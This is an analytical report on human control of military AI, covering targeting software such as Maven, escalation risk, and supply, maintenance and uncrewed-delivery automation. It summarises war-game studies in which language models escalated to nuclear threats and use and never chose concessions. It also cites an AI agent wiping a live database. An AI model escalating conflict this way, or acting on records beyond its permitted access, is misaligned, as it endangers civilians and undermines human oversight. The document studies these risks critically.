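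Britain is also spending money to speed up targeting. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence chose 26 companies to develop decision-support software for Asgard, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Asgard is meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and farther away, and to help make the forces ten times as lethal within a decade. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a related project called the Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect weapons so that forces can make and carry out targeting decisions faster. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October a new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

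Critics told Computer Weekly that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians. This overstates the case, because staff who save ten minutes by using software could spend that time checking for civilians. They could also spend it on another strike, and a goal of tenfold lethality encourages them to do so.

Ukraine has the most immediate reasons to want speed. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine's digital ministry says that DELTA, a battlefield system with software for planning and directing strikes, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. POST repeats this figure.

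Russia and China endorse human control in principle but define it loosely. Russia told the UN experts in 2022 that each state should choose its own forms of control. In a paper to the same group, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that, among other features, cannot be stopped once started and kill indiscriminately, which few armed forces would want. China had written in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon.

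China and Russia are among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists the others as the United States, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on the list.

A British official told the Financial Times that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". This contradicts what those adversaries say in public, but it may still describe what they do. For instance, it remains unclear how far people take part in the final decisions of Russia's Lancet drones.

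### Escalation faster than governments can react

If both sides let machines act at machine speed, the machines may react to each other before either government understands what is happening. Suppose two drone fleets respond to each other every two seconds, and each response is 10% stronger than the last. After 48 seconds, or 24 steps, the response is about ten times as strong as the first. If officers took an hour over each step, the same growth would take a day, giving either government time to stop it.

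If each response were 10% weaker than the last, the exchange would die out at any speed. A rule that limits the strength of responses can therefore matter more than one that slows them down. But each side writes only its own rule and cannot inspect the other's. Even a rule of matching the enemy exactly will cause escalation if the sensors tend to exaggerate what the enemy has done.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour as automated traders reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has used the case to warn of a "flash war", in which no body like an exchange could impose a pause on both sides. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence,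 though, especially since its human players had to imagine how the machines would behave.

Time helps people tell an accident from an attack, as an incident in May 2026 showed. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, by mistake, and people could establish that nobody had meant to attack Latvia. A defence system programmed to strike back at the launch site would have treated the impact as an attack.

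### War games with language models

Researchers have also asked language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to make a government's decisions in simulated crises. These simulations are more relevant to the intended use of AI agents in planning and battle management than to weapons that fire by themselves.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

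*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

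| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Both of its all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents that pushed already extreme choices to the maximum, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

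Computer Weekly ran the headline that AI "chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises". That figure matches the share of Payne's games in which both sides gave nuclear signals, a level that includes alerts and posturing without the use of any weapon. The design also encouraged aggression. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return, and every game ended with a winner. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the story, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios.

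Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger and simpler test. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. The share of escalation answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The average rate of threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States.

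The most useful result for commanders is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency alone does not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

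GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never chose nuclear use in the questionnaire. The two rates measure different things, since a game contains many decisions and a questionnaire item only one, but the gap still suggests that neither should be quoted as the model's general tendency. Small changes in design can also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one decision in a fictional contest where launching was always the winning move, varying only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Because the rules rewarded a launch, the game can measure the effect of language but not how often a model would advise a strike in a real crisis.

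None of these games shows that AI would start a war. The models had no intelligence staff to question or allies to consult, and no official could reject their advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. In an earlier US–China game, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. The games also proceed in turns, so they do not test whether fast systems would act faster than governments can respond.

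The game results bear on testing, which the speed view relies on to replace approval at the moment of action. A tester who tried GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was restrained. Test results also apply only to the versions tested, and the Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of this view answer that one side's restraint does not slow the other. This is true of a missile in flight, which arrives at the same moment whatever the defender's policy. Letting a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles also carries a limited risk of escalation, as long as they hit only missiles.

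The argument from speed is much weaker for retaliation than for interception. A government that retaliates an hour later may lose little if its forces can survive the first attack. During the Cold War, missile submarines gave leaders time to confirm that an attack was real before launching. Dispersed forces and jam-resistant radio links can do the same in conventional war. They cost money, but they make it less risky to wait for a person to decide. A commander could then automate interception and still require human approval for any attack on the enemy's territory.

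Both sides can also make the argument for speed. If each lets its machines act alone because it expects the other to do the same, neither gains a speed advantage and both have less time to stop a mistake. An agreement to keep humans supervising these weapons would leave both better off, but inspectors could hardly verify it, since a software update can quickly turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

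Visible behaviour is easier to regulate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should act near each other at sea, without inspecting anything on board. Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed in 2021 that states negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. Each navy could keep its software secret, and programmers on both sides would work from the same rules for close encounters.

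## The view that control must cover the software behind the weapon

Agreements on how drones and warships behave apply to the machine that moves or fires, but some analysts think the decisions most in need of control happen earlier, in software that gathers reports, finds targets and matches them with weapons. Armed forces now use such decision-support systems mainly to plan attacks, choose targets and assess the results, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026). The same software increasingly handles supply data, and it runs on networks that an enemy can attack. If rules treat sustainment, cyber operations and combat separately, they can miss an error that starts in one and causes harm in another.

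### Treating the software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, want the Pentagon to change its definition of an autonomous weapon so that it explicitly covers both munitions and the software that commands them. In their CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they point out that Directive 3000.09 already defines such a weapon by what it does. A program on a server therefore meets that definition if it can choose a target and send a drone to attack it without further human intervention.

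CSIS wants the US government to own this kind of software, build it quickly and start experimenting with autonomy in exercises. Its model is Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send by chatbot, and it helps Ukraine manage about 400 types of drone. Drones fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, so CSIS regards the software that coordinates them as the real fighting system.

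The proposal is less clear about which systems it would cover. The formal definition covers only software that selects and engages targets without a person, so it leaves out any system that waits for a person's approval, however much of the work the system has already done. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would apply to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include the program that orders spare parts, since an aircraft repaired with those parts can drop bombs.

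Just Security prefers a smaller update to the directive, but also finds it unclear where AI agents that propose plans would fit. It describes drones that can attack by themselves, though forces reportedly use them only with an operator approving each attack. Like these drones, a targeting program could change category if a commander switched off the approval step.

The ICRC is concerned that software can weaken a commander's legal judgement even if it does not itself fire a weapon. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the data may be biased, that the enemy may deceive the software, and that what the software learned in peacetime may be useless once both sides change how they operate. When several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can "compound or cascade" through the rest. The ICRC therefore wants legal reviews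 to include decision-support software that forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one. It would also rule out some uses, such as feeding target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It accepts that software which helps planners choose a weapon can reduce civilian harm.

Academic researchers on targeting object to calling these systems mere tools, because the software influences what officers look at and how long they have to consider it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will decline gradually as states accept probabilities in place of legal judgements. The campaign group Article 36 goes furthest. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist.

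### How the Maven Smart System works

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone footage automatically. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that about 80,000 people use it, a figure based partly on Palantir's own claims about growth.

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked at the edge of a village. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The version at US Central Command used 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

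A user then turns the detection into a target with a few clicks and moves it into a workflow, where staff develop it and decide its priority. Language models can help at this stage. A former Maven technology chief said they can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts work out possible courses of action.

Next, a recommendation program ranks the aircraft, artillery or other forces that could attack the launcher. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The program also considers which munition suits the target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The user picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that Maven connects directly to the Army's system for controlling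 artillery, so it sends the target and the firing order to the guns once a person approves.

When the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated Maven in March 2026, he described part of the process as "left click, right click, left click". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and denied that AI was running the war with Iran. US strike planning involves more people than the video suggests. Intelligence staff also list buildings that forces must not strike, a "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander, according to an outline by Shashank Joshi of The Economist that Defense One (2026) summarises. Maven shortens some of these steps.

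Maven has also reduced the number of people needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison probably overstates the software's performance. But Maven also helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At that rate, one error in shared data could affect many strikes before anyone traced it.

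### Where fuel and ammunition data enter

Maven takes fuel and ammunition into account when it ranks the forces that could attack, since an aircraft without enough fuel is a poor choice and a unit can fire only the ammunition it has. When planners match weapons to targets for air strikes, they have to consider the available weapons, aircraft, crews, tankers and fuel in the same calculation as the limits on civilian harm.

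Much of the supply data still reaches planners in spreadsheets, emails and phone calls. Army units report their stocks of fuel and ammunition, and their needs for up to 72 hours ahead, in documents called LOGSTATs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say these reports have a reputation for being "incomplete and inaccurate". They propose putting them into Maven, which could then draft ammunition orders as the target list changed.

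Their tool does not exist yet, but the Pentagon is moving toward it. Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven was expanding to supply, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). He added that the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

A shared database would prevent some serious mistakes. When headquarters keep separate copies of a target list, an officer with an old copy may attack a building that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. But a wrong entry in a shared database reaches everyone at once.

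### The Pentagon's agent network and shared models

In June 2026 the Pentagon began adding AI agents to this work. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon is developing them with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, Palantir, and a newer company, Lumbra. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight.

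The Pentagon says its AI does not select targets by itself, but whether that is true depends on what counts as selecting. If agents reduce 3,000 detections to three options, they have rejected 2,997 before the commander chooses among the three.

Agents can change data as well as read it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of an AI company, about a firm whose agent wiped a live database. An agent with permission to edit ammunition records could do similar damage, and the targeting staff who relied on those records might not know that the agent had access.

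The language models behind these agents can be used in more than one domain. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, and Palantir's documentation lists a language model among the tools for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Those decisions are mostly paperwork, but the same platform also uses language models to analyse the battlefield. Google's Gemini agents began with routine jobs on the Pentagon's unclassified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that classified and top-secret networks would follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven companies agreed in May to put their AI on military networks for "lawful operational use". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes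 that the US military is building generative AI into how it develops operational concepts and uses intelligence, as well as into writing and coding.

A shared model can bring the same fault into very different jobs. A model that confuses the day and the month in foreign dates might put the wrong delivery date in a supply memo, or present last month's sighting as this morning's in a target summary. Tests on memos would not reveal how much harm the second mistake could do. But heavy office use might give the targeting staff early warning of the fault, provided the office workers' complaints reached them.

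### How a wrong ammunition count could kill civilians

In a variation on the earlier example of the rocket launcher at the edge of the village, Maven also reads stock reports. A nearby artillery battery has just received twenty guided shells. Before the supply clerk can record the delivery, the program that defends the network wrongly flags her computer as infected and disconnects it. Maven still shows no guided shells for the battery, so it recommends a salvo of unguided ones.

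Suppose the guided shell would kill 0.1 civilians on average and the salvo 1.1. The missing entry would then raise expected civilian deaths by one. If the same kind of fault affected 2% of 1,000 strikes, about 20 more civilians would die. These figures are invented, but a less accurate weapon usually puts more people nearby at risk.

The officer who approves the strike could check everything on the screen and find no mistake, because the launcher is real, its position is right, and the estimate of civilian harm is accurate for the salvo. But the screen does not show the better weapon. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when they choose weapons, and the officer would reasonably believe she had.

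The opposite error is much easier to catch. If Maven showed twenty guided shells that the battery did not have, the gunners would report the error as soon as they were ordered to fire them. A count that is too low can go unnoticed for days, because nobody tries to fire the uncounted shells.

If a clerk used the wrong count only to order more shells, the mistake would waste some money and truck space. In the model of when review is worthwhile, the loss from an error therefore depends on every decision that uses the number, not only the one it was recorded for. US rules do not take these other uses into account. No directive sets a level of human judgement for the stock record, and nobody has to approve the disconnection. The officer properly approves the strike, so the wrong weapon would be fired even if everyone followed the rules.

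An experienced weaponeer might prevent this by phoning the battery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets in air operations and expect people to keep doing it. But a cell of 20 people has less time for phone calls than one of 2,000, especially if it has a thousand targets to process.

### Could anyone review all this software?

The main objection to this view is that the workload would overwhelm reviewers. If a clerk's entry can affect a strike, almost any program might need a review. By May 2026 the Pentagon had deployed more than 100,000 AI agents on its GenAI.mil platform, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China*. If each agent took one working day to review, a team of ten would need about 45 years. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division is already badly short of staff. A defence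 intelligence security official told Defense One that even tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the publication added that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

Approval is already slow for ordinary software. Stanley said that getting from a first call for proposals to permission to run on military networks "could be 18 months". More reviews would delay programs that forecast pump failures, as well as programs that might save lives. NDTV reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public sites such as Google Maps, so that people can look into anything odd. A long wait for that check could lead to more deaths than a quick, imperfect review of the software.

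Supporters of wider control can reply that only outputs that shape a decision to use force need review. The ICRC's recommendation follows this principle and would cover Maven even though a person approves each strike, whereas CSIS's formal definition would not. An agent that drafts leave forms would need no legal review, and neither would the ammunition database while only supply clerks used it. The database would need one when somebody connected it to the targeting software, because the ICRC wants a new review whenever forces put a system to a new use.

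This would make the work manageable. If 1% of the 100,000 agents contributed to such decisions and each took one person 20 days to review, about 90 people could finish in a year. A department with a workforce of three million could spare them, though they would have to repeat some of the work after updates.

Deciding what "shapes" a decision is hard. For example, a forecast that a pump will fail may ground one aircraft, so that the only one left available carries heavier bombs. Testers could answer much of this question by rerunning past strike plans with false stock counts, late reports or grounded aircraft and seeing when the recommended target or weapon changed. Inputs that often changed the result would get a full review, and those that rarely did would get spot checks.

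Better screens could also help users catch some errors at little cost. The ICRC wants users to be able to see how current the data are and challenge the software's recommendations. In the launcher example, Maven could list the guided shell as rejected because the last report, 26 hours old, showed none in stock, so the officer would know whom to call.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole chain. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may rely too heavily on suppliers to ensure that military AI is lawful. Palantir can test Maven, and the model companies can test their models, but neither controls how a clerk records shells. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a formal acquisition program by the end of September, partly to ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. Those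 tests will miss the ammunition error if they cover only Maven and not the accuracy of the stock data. The Army, Navy and Air Force are also building their own command software, so reviewers would have to trace the data through those systems too.

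## Whether mistakes in supply and maintenance are low-risk

The four views differ on weapons but mostly treat supply and maintenance as safe to automate. The record supports this for orders and forecasts that people can correct in time, but not for aircraft safety, the care of wounded soldiers or supplies that a unit needs urgently.

In July 2017 a US Marine Corps KC-130T transport aircraft broke up over Mississippi, killing all 16 people on board. Investigators traced the crash to corrosion that a depot had failed to remove from a propeller blade during an overhaul in 2011. The mistake had no visible effect until the crash almost six years later, when it was too late to correct. AI played no part, but a program that judges the condition of parts could make a similar mistake.

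### How a program predicts a failure

Mechanics traditionally repair equipment when it breaks or service it on a fixed schedule. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a tyre, which a unit can drive on until it bursts, perhaps damaging the suspension too, or replace every 30,000 miles whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance aims to replace the tyre shortly before it would fail.

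On a helicopter, for example, sensors record a hydraulic pump's vibration, temperature and pressure in flight, and a mechanic downloads the readings after landing. A failure model compares them with readings from earlier pumps, some of which failed soon afterwards, and gives the pump a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is above the threshold the maintenance staff have set, say 60, the software drafts a work order to replace the pump and reserves a spare. Some failure models use machine learning, but a simple statistical rule can also work.

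People exercise much of their control by setting the threshold. Suppose 20 of a fleet's 1,000 pumps will fail in the next month unless mechanics replace them, and each replacement costs $5,000. The table compares three thresholds, first for trucks and then for helicopters, using invented figures.

| Replace pumps that score above | Failures prevented | Failures missed | Needless replacements | Total cost if a failure costs $20,000 (truck) | Total cost if a failure costs $1 million (helicopter) |
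|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions used | 0 | 20 | 0 | $400,000 | $20 million |
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 4 | $300,000 | $12.1 million |
| 60 | 14 | 6 | 40 | $390,000 | $6.3 million |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | 180 | $1.03 million | $3.0 million |

For the trucks, 80 is the best of these thresholds, and a threshold of 40 costs more than twice as much as having no program. For the helicopters, 40 is the best. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 prevents four more failures and uses 144 more pumps, or $180,000 per failure prevented, so it is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than that.

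Even at 40, two helicopter pumps fail. Replacing all 1,000 on a schedule would prevent those failures too if the new pumps are sound, but it would add about $4 million in pump costs. Officers might reasonably pay that if a failure could kill a crew. For parts like these, a prediction is a good reason to make a repair early but a poor reason to postpone one.

A low threshold also causes problems that the table leaves out. The supply system has to find 198 pumps in a month when only 20 would have failed. Mechanics discover that about nine in ten of the pumps they removed were healthy, and they may start to ignore the program, including its 18 correct warnings.

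### What the US services did with predictions

The Pentagon told the services to start using predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO found that they had made limited progress by June 2022. They had not fully adopted it on any of the weapon systems GAO examined, and they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts of failure. The Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology, but some Army officials still considered it somewhat experimental.

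The services did report successes. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that they had avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty parts on H-1 helicopters. Navy incidents in which a lack of oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure impaired a pilot rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy said these fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019.

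These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the services were assessing their own programs and mostly lacked measures designed for the purpose. Army officials told GAO that they didn't have the data to show that predictions had caused any improvement in readiness. Besides examples of detected faults, such as one in a gearbox, a commander choosing a threshold needs to know how many faults the program missed and how many healthy parts it condemned.

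In a trial on the destroyer USS Mason, the crew did not act on the program's prompts, partly because some of its algorithms were wrong. In a second trial, with corrected algorithms and coaching, the crew acted on more of the prompts. Their scepticism in the first trial kept them from doing unnecessary work, but it would have been dangerous if one of the ignored prompts had been right.

Correct predictions did not always lead to repairs. Air Force officials said they had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. Units normally send many broken military parts back to a depot to be overhauled and reused. A unit that acts on a prediction needs the replacement before it can send back the old part, which increases demand on a supply system that is already short of parts.

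Since then the services have done more to organise predictive maintenance than to measure it. By January 2026 GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations. Every service had chosen an organisation to lead the work, and all but the Marine Corps had an implementation plan that satisfied GAO. Six of the seven open recommendations were about measuring or monitoring results. The Army expected its first formal programs in fiscal year 2027 and thought its metrics might follow the same timetable. The Air Force had planned to finish its own metrics by December 2025 but had not told GAO whether it had.

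The Navy is ahead of the other services in measuring results. In April 2025 it issued guidance on reporting them every year, and it has built a dashboard to track them. It can therefore check whether it met its earlier goal of cutting the unplanned share of F/A-18 maintenance from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. The other services would find it harder to defend a policy of letting the software act and auditing it later, because they do not yet have the measurements an audit would use.

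### Forecasting demand and screening suppliers

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and stores much of the fuel, food, medicine and spare parts that US forces use. It uses past orders and planned activity to forecast what units will need, then compares that with the stock and suppliers' delivery times. In 2025 Major General David Sanford, the agency's director of logistics operations, said its forecasts were about 60% accurate and that it hoped to reach 85% with the help of AI.

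An average like that is a poor measure of the danger. The agency can tolerate the remaining errors if they affect boots and printer paper, but if they affect a valve that takes 18 months to make, aircraft may be grounded for that long. Shortages also do more harm than surpluses, since a hundred missing valves stop a squadron, while a hundred extra ones only take up shelf space. A planner with limited time should therefore review low forecasts for essential parts with long delivery times, and let software order most of the rest.

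Better forecasts can also make mistakes harder to correct if they lead an army to keep smaller stockpiles. In *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, Aguirre (2026) argues that the US Army should use AI to predict demand for fuel, ammunition, medical supplies and parts, so that it can deliver them just in time and stockpile less. But a stockpile gives planners time to notice and fix a bad forecast. Aguirre also expects an enemy in the Pacific to attack ports and depots and possibly blockade supply routes. In those conditions, past consumption is a poor guide to demand, and a replacement shipment may never arrive.

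Logistics agencies also use software to look for suppliers that might sell counterfeit or substandard parts. Bad suppliers are rare, so even a good program mostly flags honest ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suppliers are bad, and the program flags 80 of those along with 5% of the others. It will flag 575 companies, of which 495 are honest. The list would still be very useful to investigators, because about one in seven companies on it is bad, compared with one in a hundred overall. But if the software automatically excluded all 575, it would cut off the honest companies too, some of which might be the only makers of a part, and it would still miss 20 bad suppliers.

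### Deliveries without a crew

From 2011 to 2014 the US Marines used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters in Afghanistan to carry supplies to outposts, which reduced the need for convoys on roads with buried bombs. The helicopters followed programmed routes while operators on the ground watched and could take over. They delivered more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo, about 2,000 tonnes. In June 2013 one crashed during a delivery after meeting an unexpected tailwind. Nobody was hurt, and because no pilot was aboard, the loss was mainly money and cargo.

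Ukraine now uses uncrewed delivery on a much larger scale. Its defence ministry aimed to field 15,000 ground robots in 2025. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or roughly 240 a day. That total includes combat missions, but much of the robots' work is carrying supplies forward and wounded soldiers back through areas where drones attack any vehicle they find.

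These robots mostly depend on remote drivers. In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described how it had used one called Maul to rescue a wounded soldier trapped for 33 days behind Russian positions, after six earlier attempts had failed. Maul drove 64 kilometres in about six hours and kept going on a damaged wheel after hitting a mine. The rescue shows how valuable such a robot can be when no crew can reach the casualty, but the six failures are a better guide to how far a patient can rely on one.

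#### US ground robots

The US Army wants robots for similar work. In MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*, an Army official explains that moving one wounded soldier on foot can take four others and is exhausting over long distances in Pacific heat. In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested ground vehicles from six companies. Evaluators saw some struggle with the terrain and others carry their loads too high to remain stable.

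A resupply robot that tips over while carrying water causes a delay, but if it is carrying a casualty, the soldier may die. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that six vendors are to build resupply vehicles for the Army that can also evacuate casualties. A vehicle that has carried cargo safely for months may still need a separate approval before it carries people.

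#### The Army's resupply vessels

A shortage of working boats drives the Army's plans for the sea. Military Times' *US Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* (2026) reports that the Army had about 70 vessels in the Pacific in 2024, down from 134 in 2018. Fewer than 40% of these, or fewer than 28 boats, were fit for their missions. The rate had risen only to about 40% by 2025, according to Janes.

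By October 2026 the Army wanted to buy up to 100 uncrewed vessels and add autonomy to some of its crewed ones (Trevithick, *How The U.S. Army’s 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous*, 2026). The Army's I Corps is to test a company of autonomous watercraft (MeriTalk, *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*, 2026). In 2025, Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands Army logistics in the Pacific, suggested that crewed boats would deliver combat power and uncrewed ones might carry routine supplies (Army Times, *The Army's new watercraft plan banks on autonomy, commercial ships*, 2025).

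The clearest account of how people would control such a vessel is *Autonomous Resupply Vessel (ARV)*, a call for designs from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The vessel would carry at least two standard 20-foot containers on a round trip of 1,600 nautical miles. It would cross open water by itself, obey the international rules for avoiding collisions, and run its engines without human repairs on the way. A person would steer the final approach by remote control.

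Returning control to a person near the beach is sensible, because the water there is shallow and may hold fishing boats, swimmers and friendly troops. But an enemy close to the beach may jam the link, and the published requirements do not cover what the vessel should do then. If it waits offshore, the enemy has time to find it, and if it lands without human control, it may hit someone. Commanders could decide this before each trip, when they know who is on the beach and how badly they need the cargo.

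The Navy has tested part of the idea. It is buying 30 uncrewed vessels that can carry cargo containers, and in trials each had to travel more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours on one input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. At that speed, the Army's 1,600-mile round trip would take nearly five days. The trial is good evidence that a vessel can navigate by itself for a day, but weaker evidence that an engine will run for five days with nobody aboard to fix it.

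### When a mistake can no longer be undone

People can undo a supply mistake only if they notice it and deliver the right supplies before someone needs them. If a program sends 200 shells to the wrong battery during an exercise, the Army pays for two extra truck journeys. If the program makes the same mistake when the right battery expects an attack at dawn and trucks can move only at night, someone who discovers it at four in the morning cannot correct it in time.

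Mistakes in supplying blood leave even less time for correction. In a 2017 study of US casualties evacuated by helicopter in Afghanistan, Stacy Shackelford and colleagues found that patients who received an early transfusion were more likely to survive, and the benefit was clearest when it began within 15 minutes of the helicopter reaching them. A clerk can redirect blood that has gone to the wrong depot, but blood at the wrong field hospital is no use to a patient who is already bleeding, even if the software can locate it at once.

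An enemy can also corrupt a supply plan on purpose. Aguirre warns of malware in supply databases and of false satellite-navigation signals that misdirect convoys. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff knew at once that something was wrong because its booking systems stopped. An attacker who quietly changed how much fuel a planning program expects each vehicle to burn could do more harm, since the plan would still look normal.

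Audits can catch this if auditors compare the database with something outside it, such as the number of boxes on a shelf. Suppose an attacker has altered 2% of 50,000 stock records. Auditors who count 150 items at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the attacker has altered only 20 records, all for critical parts, that chance falls to about 6%. Auditors should therefore count critical items much more often than the rest, even though that makes the sample less random. Stock records also contain innocent mistakes, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

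### Which tasks need approval and which need audit

These cases suggest that the type of human control should depend on the task. A person should approve each action when a mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrected it. Audit is enough when there is time to correct mistakes and someone measures the results.

| Task | Suggested control |
|---|---|
| Ordering routine parts or moving surplus stock | Audit, with a spending cap |
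| Telling a mechanic to inspect or replace a part early | Audit of missed failures and needless repairs |
| Postponing a safety-critical inspection, or clearing an aircraft to fly | Individual approval after inspection |
| Forecasting demand | Audit, with individual review of low forecasts for essential parts that take long to deliver |
| Excluding a supplier | Individual approval |
| Sending blood or ammunition to units in combat | A person confirms the destination and priority |
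| Driving or sailing with ordinary cargo | Limits set before departure, then audit |
| Evacuating a wounded soldier | A person chooses the patient, the destination and what the vehicle does if it loses contact |
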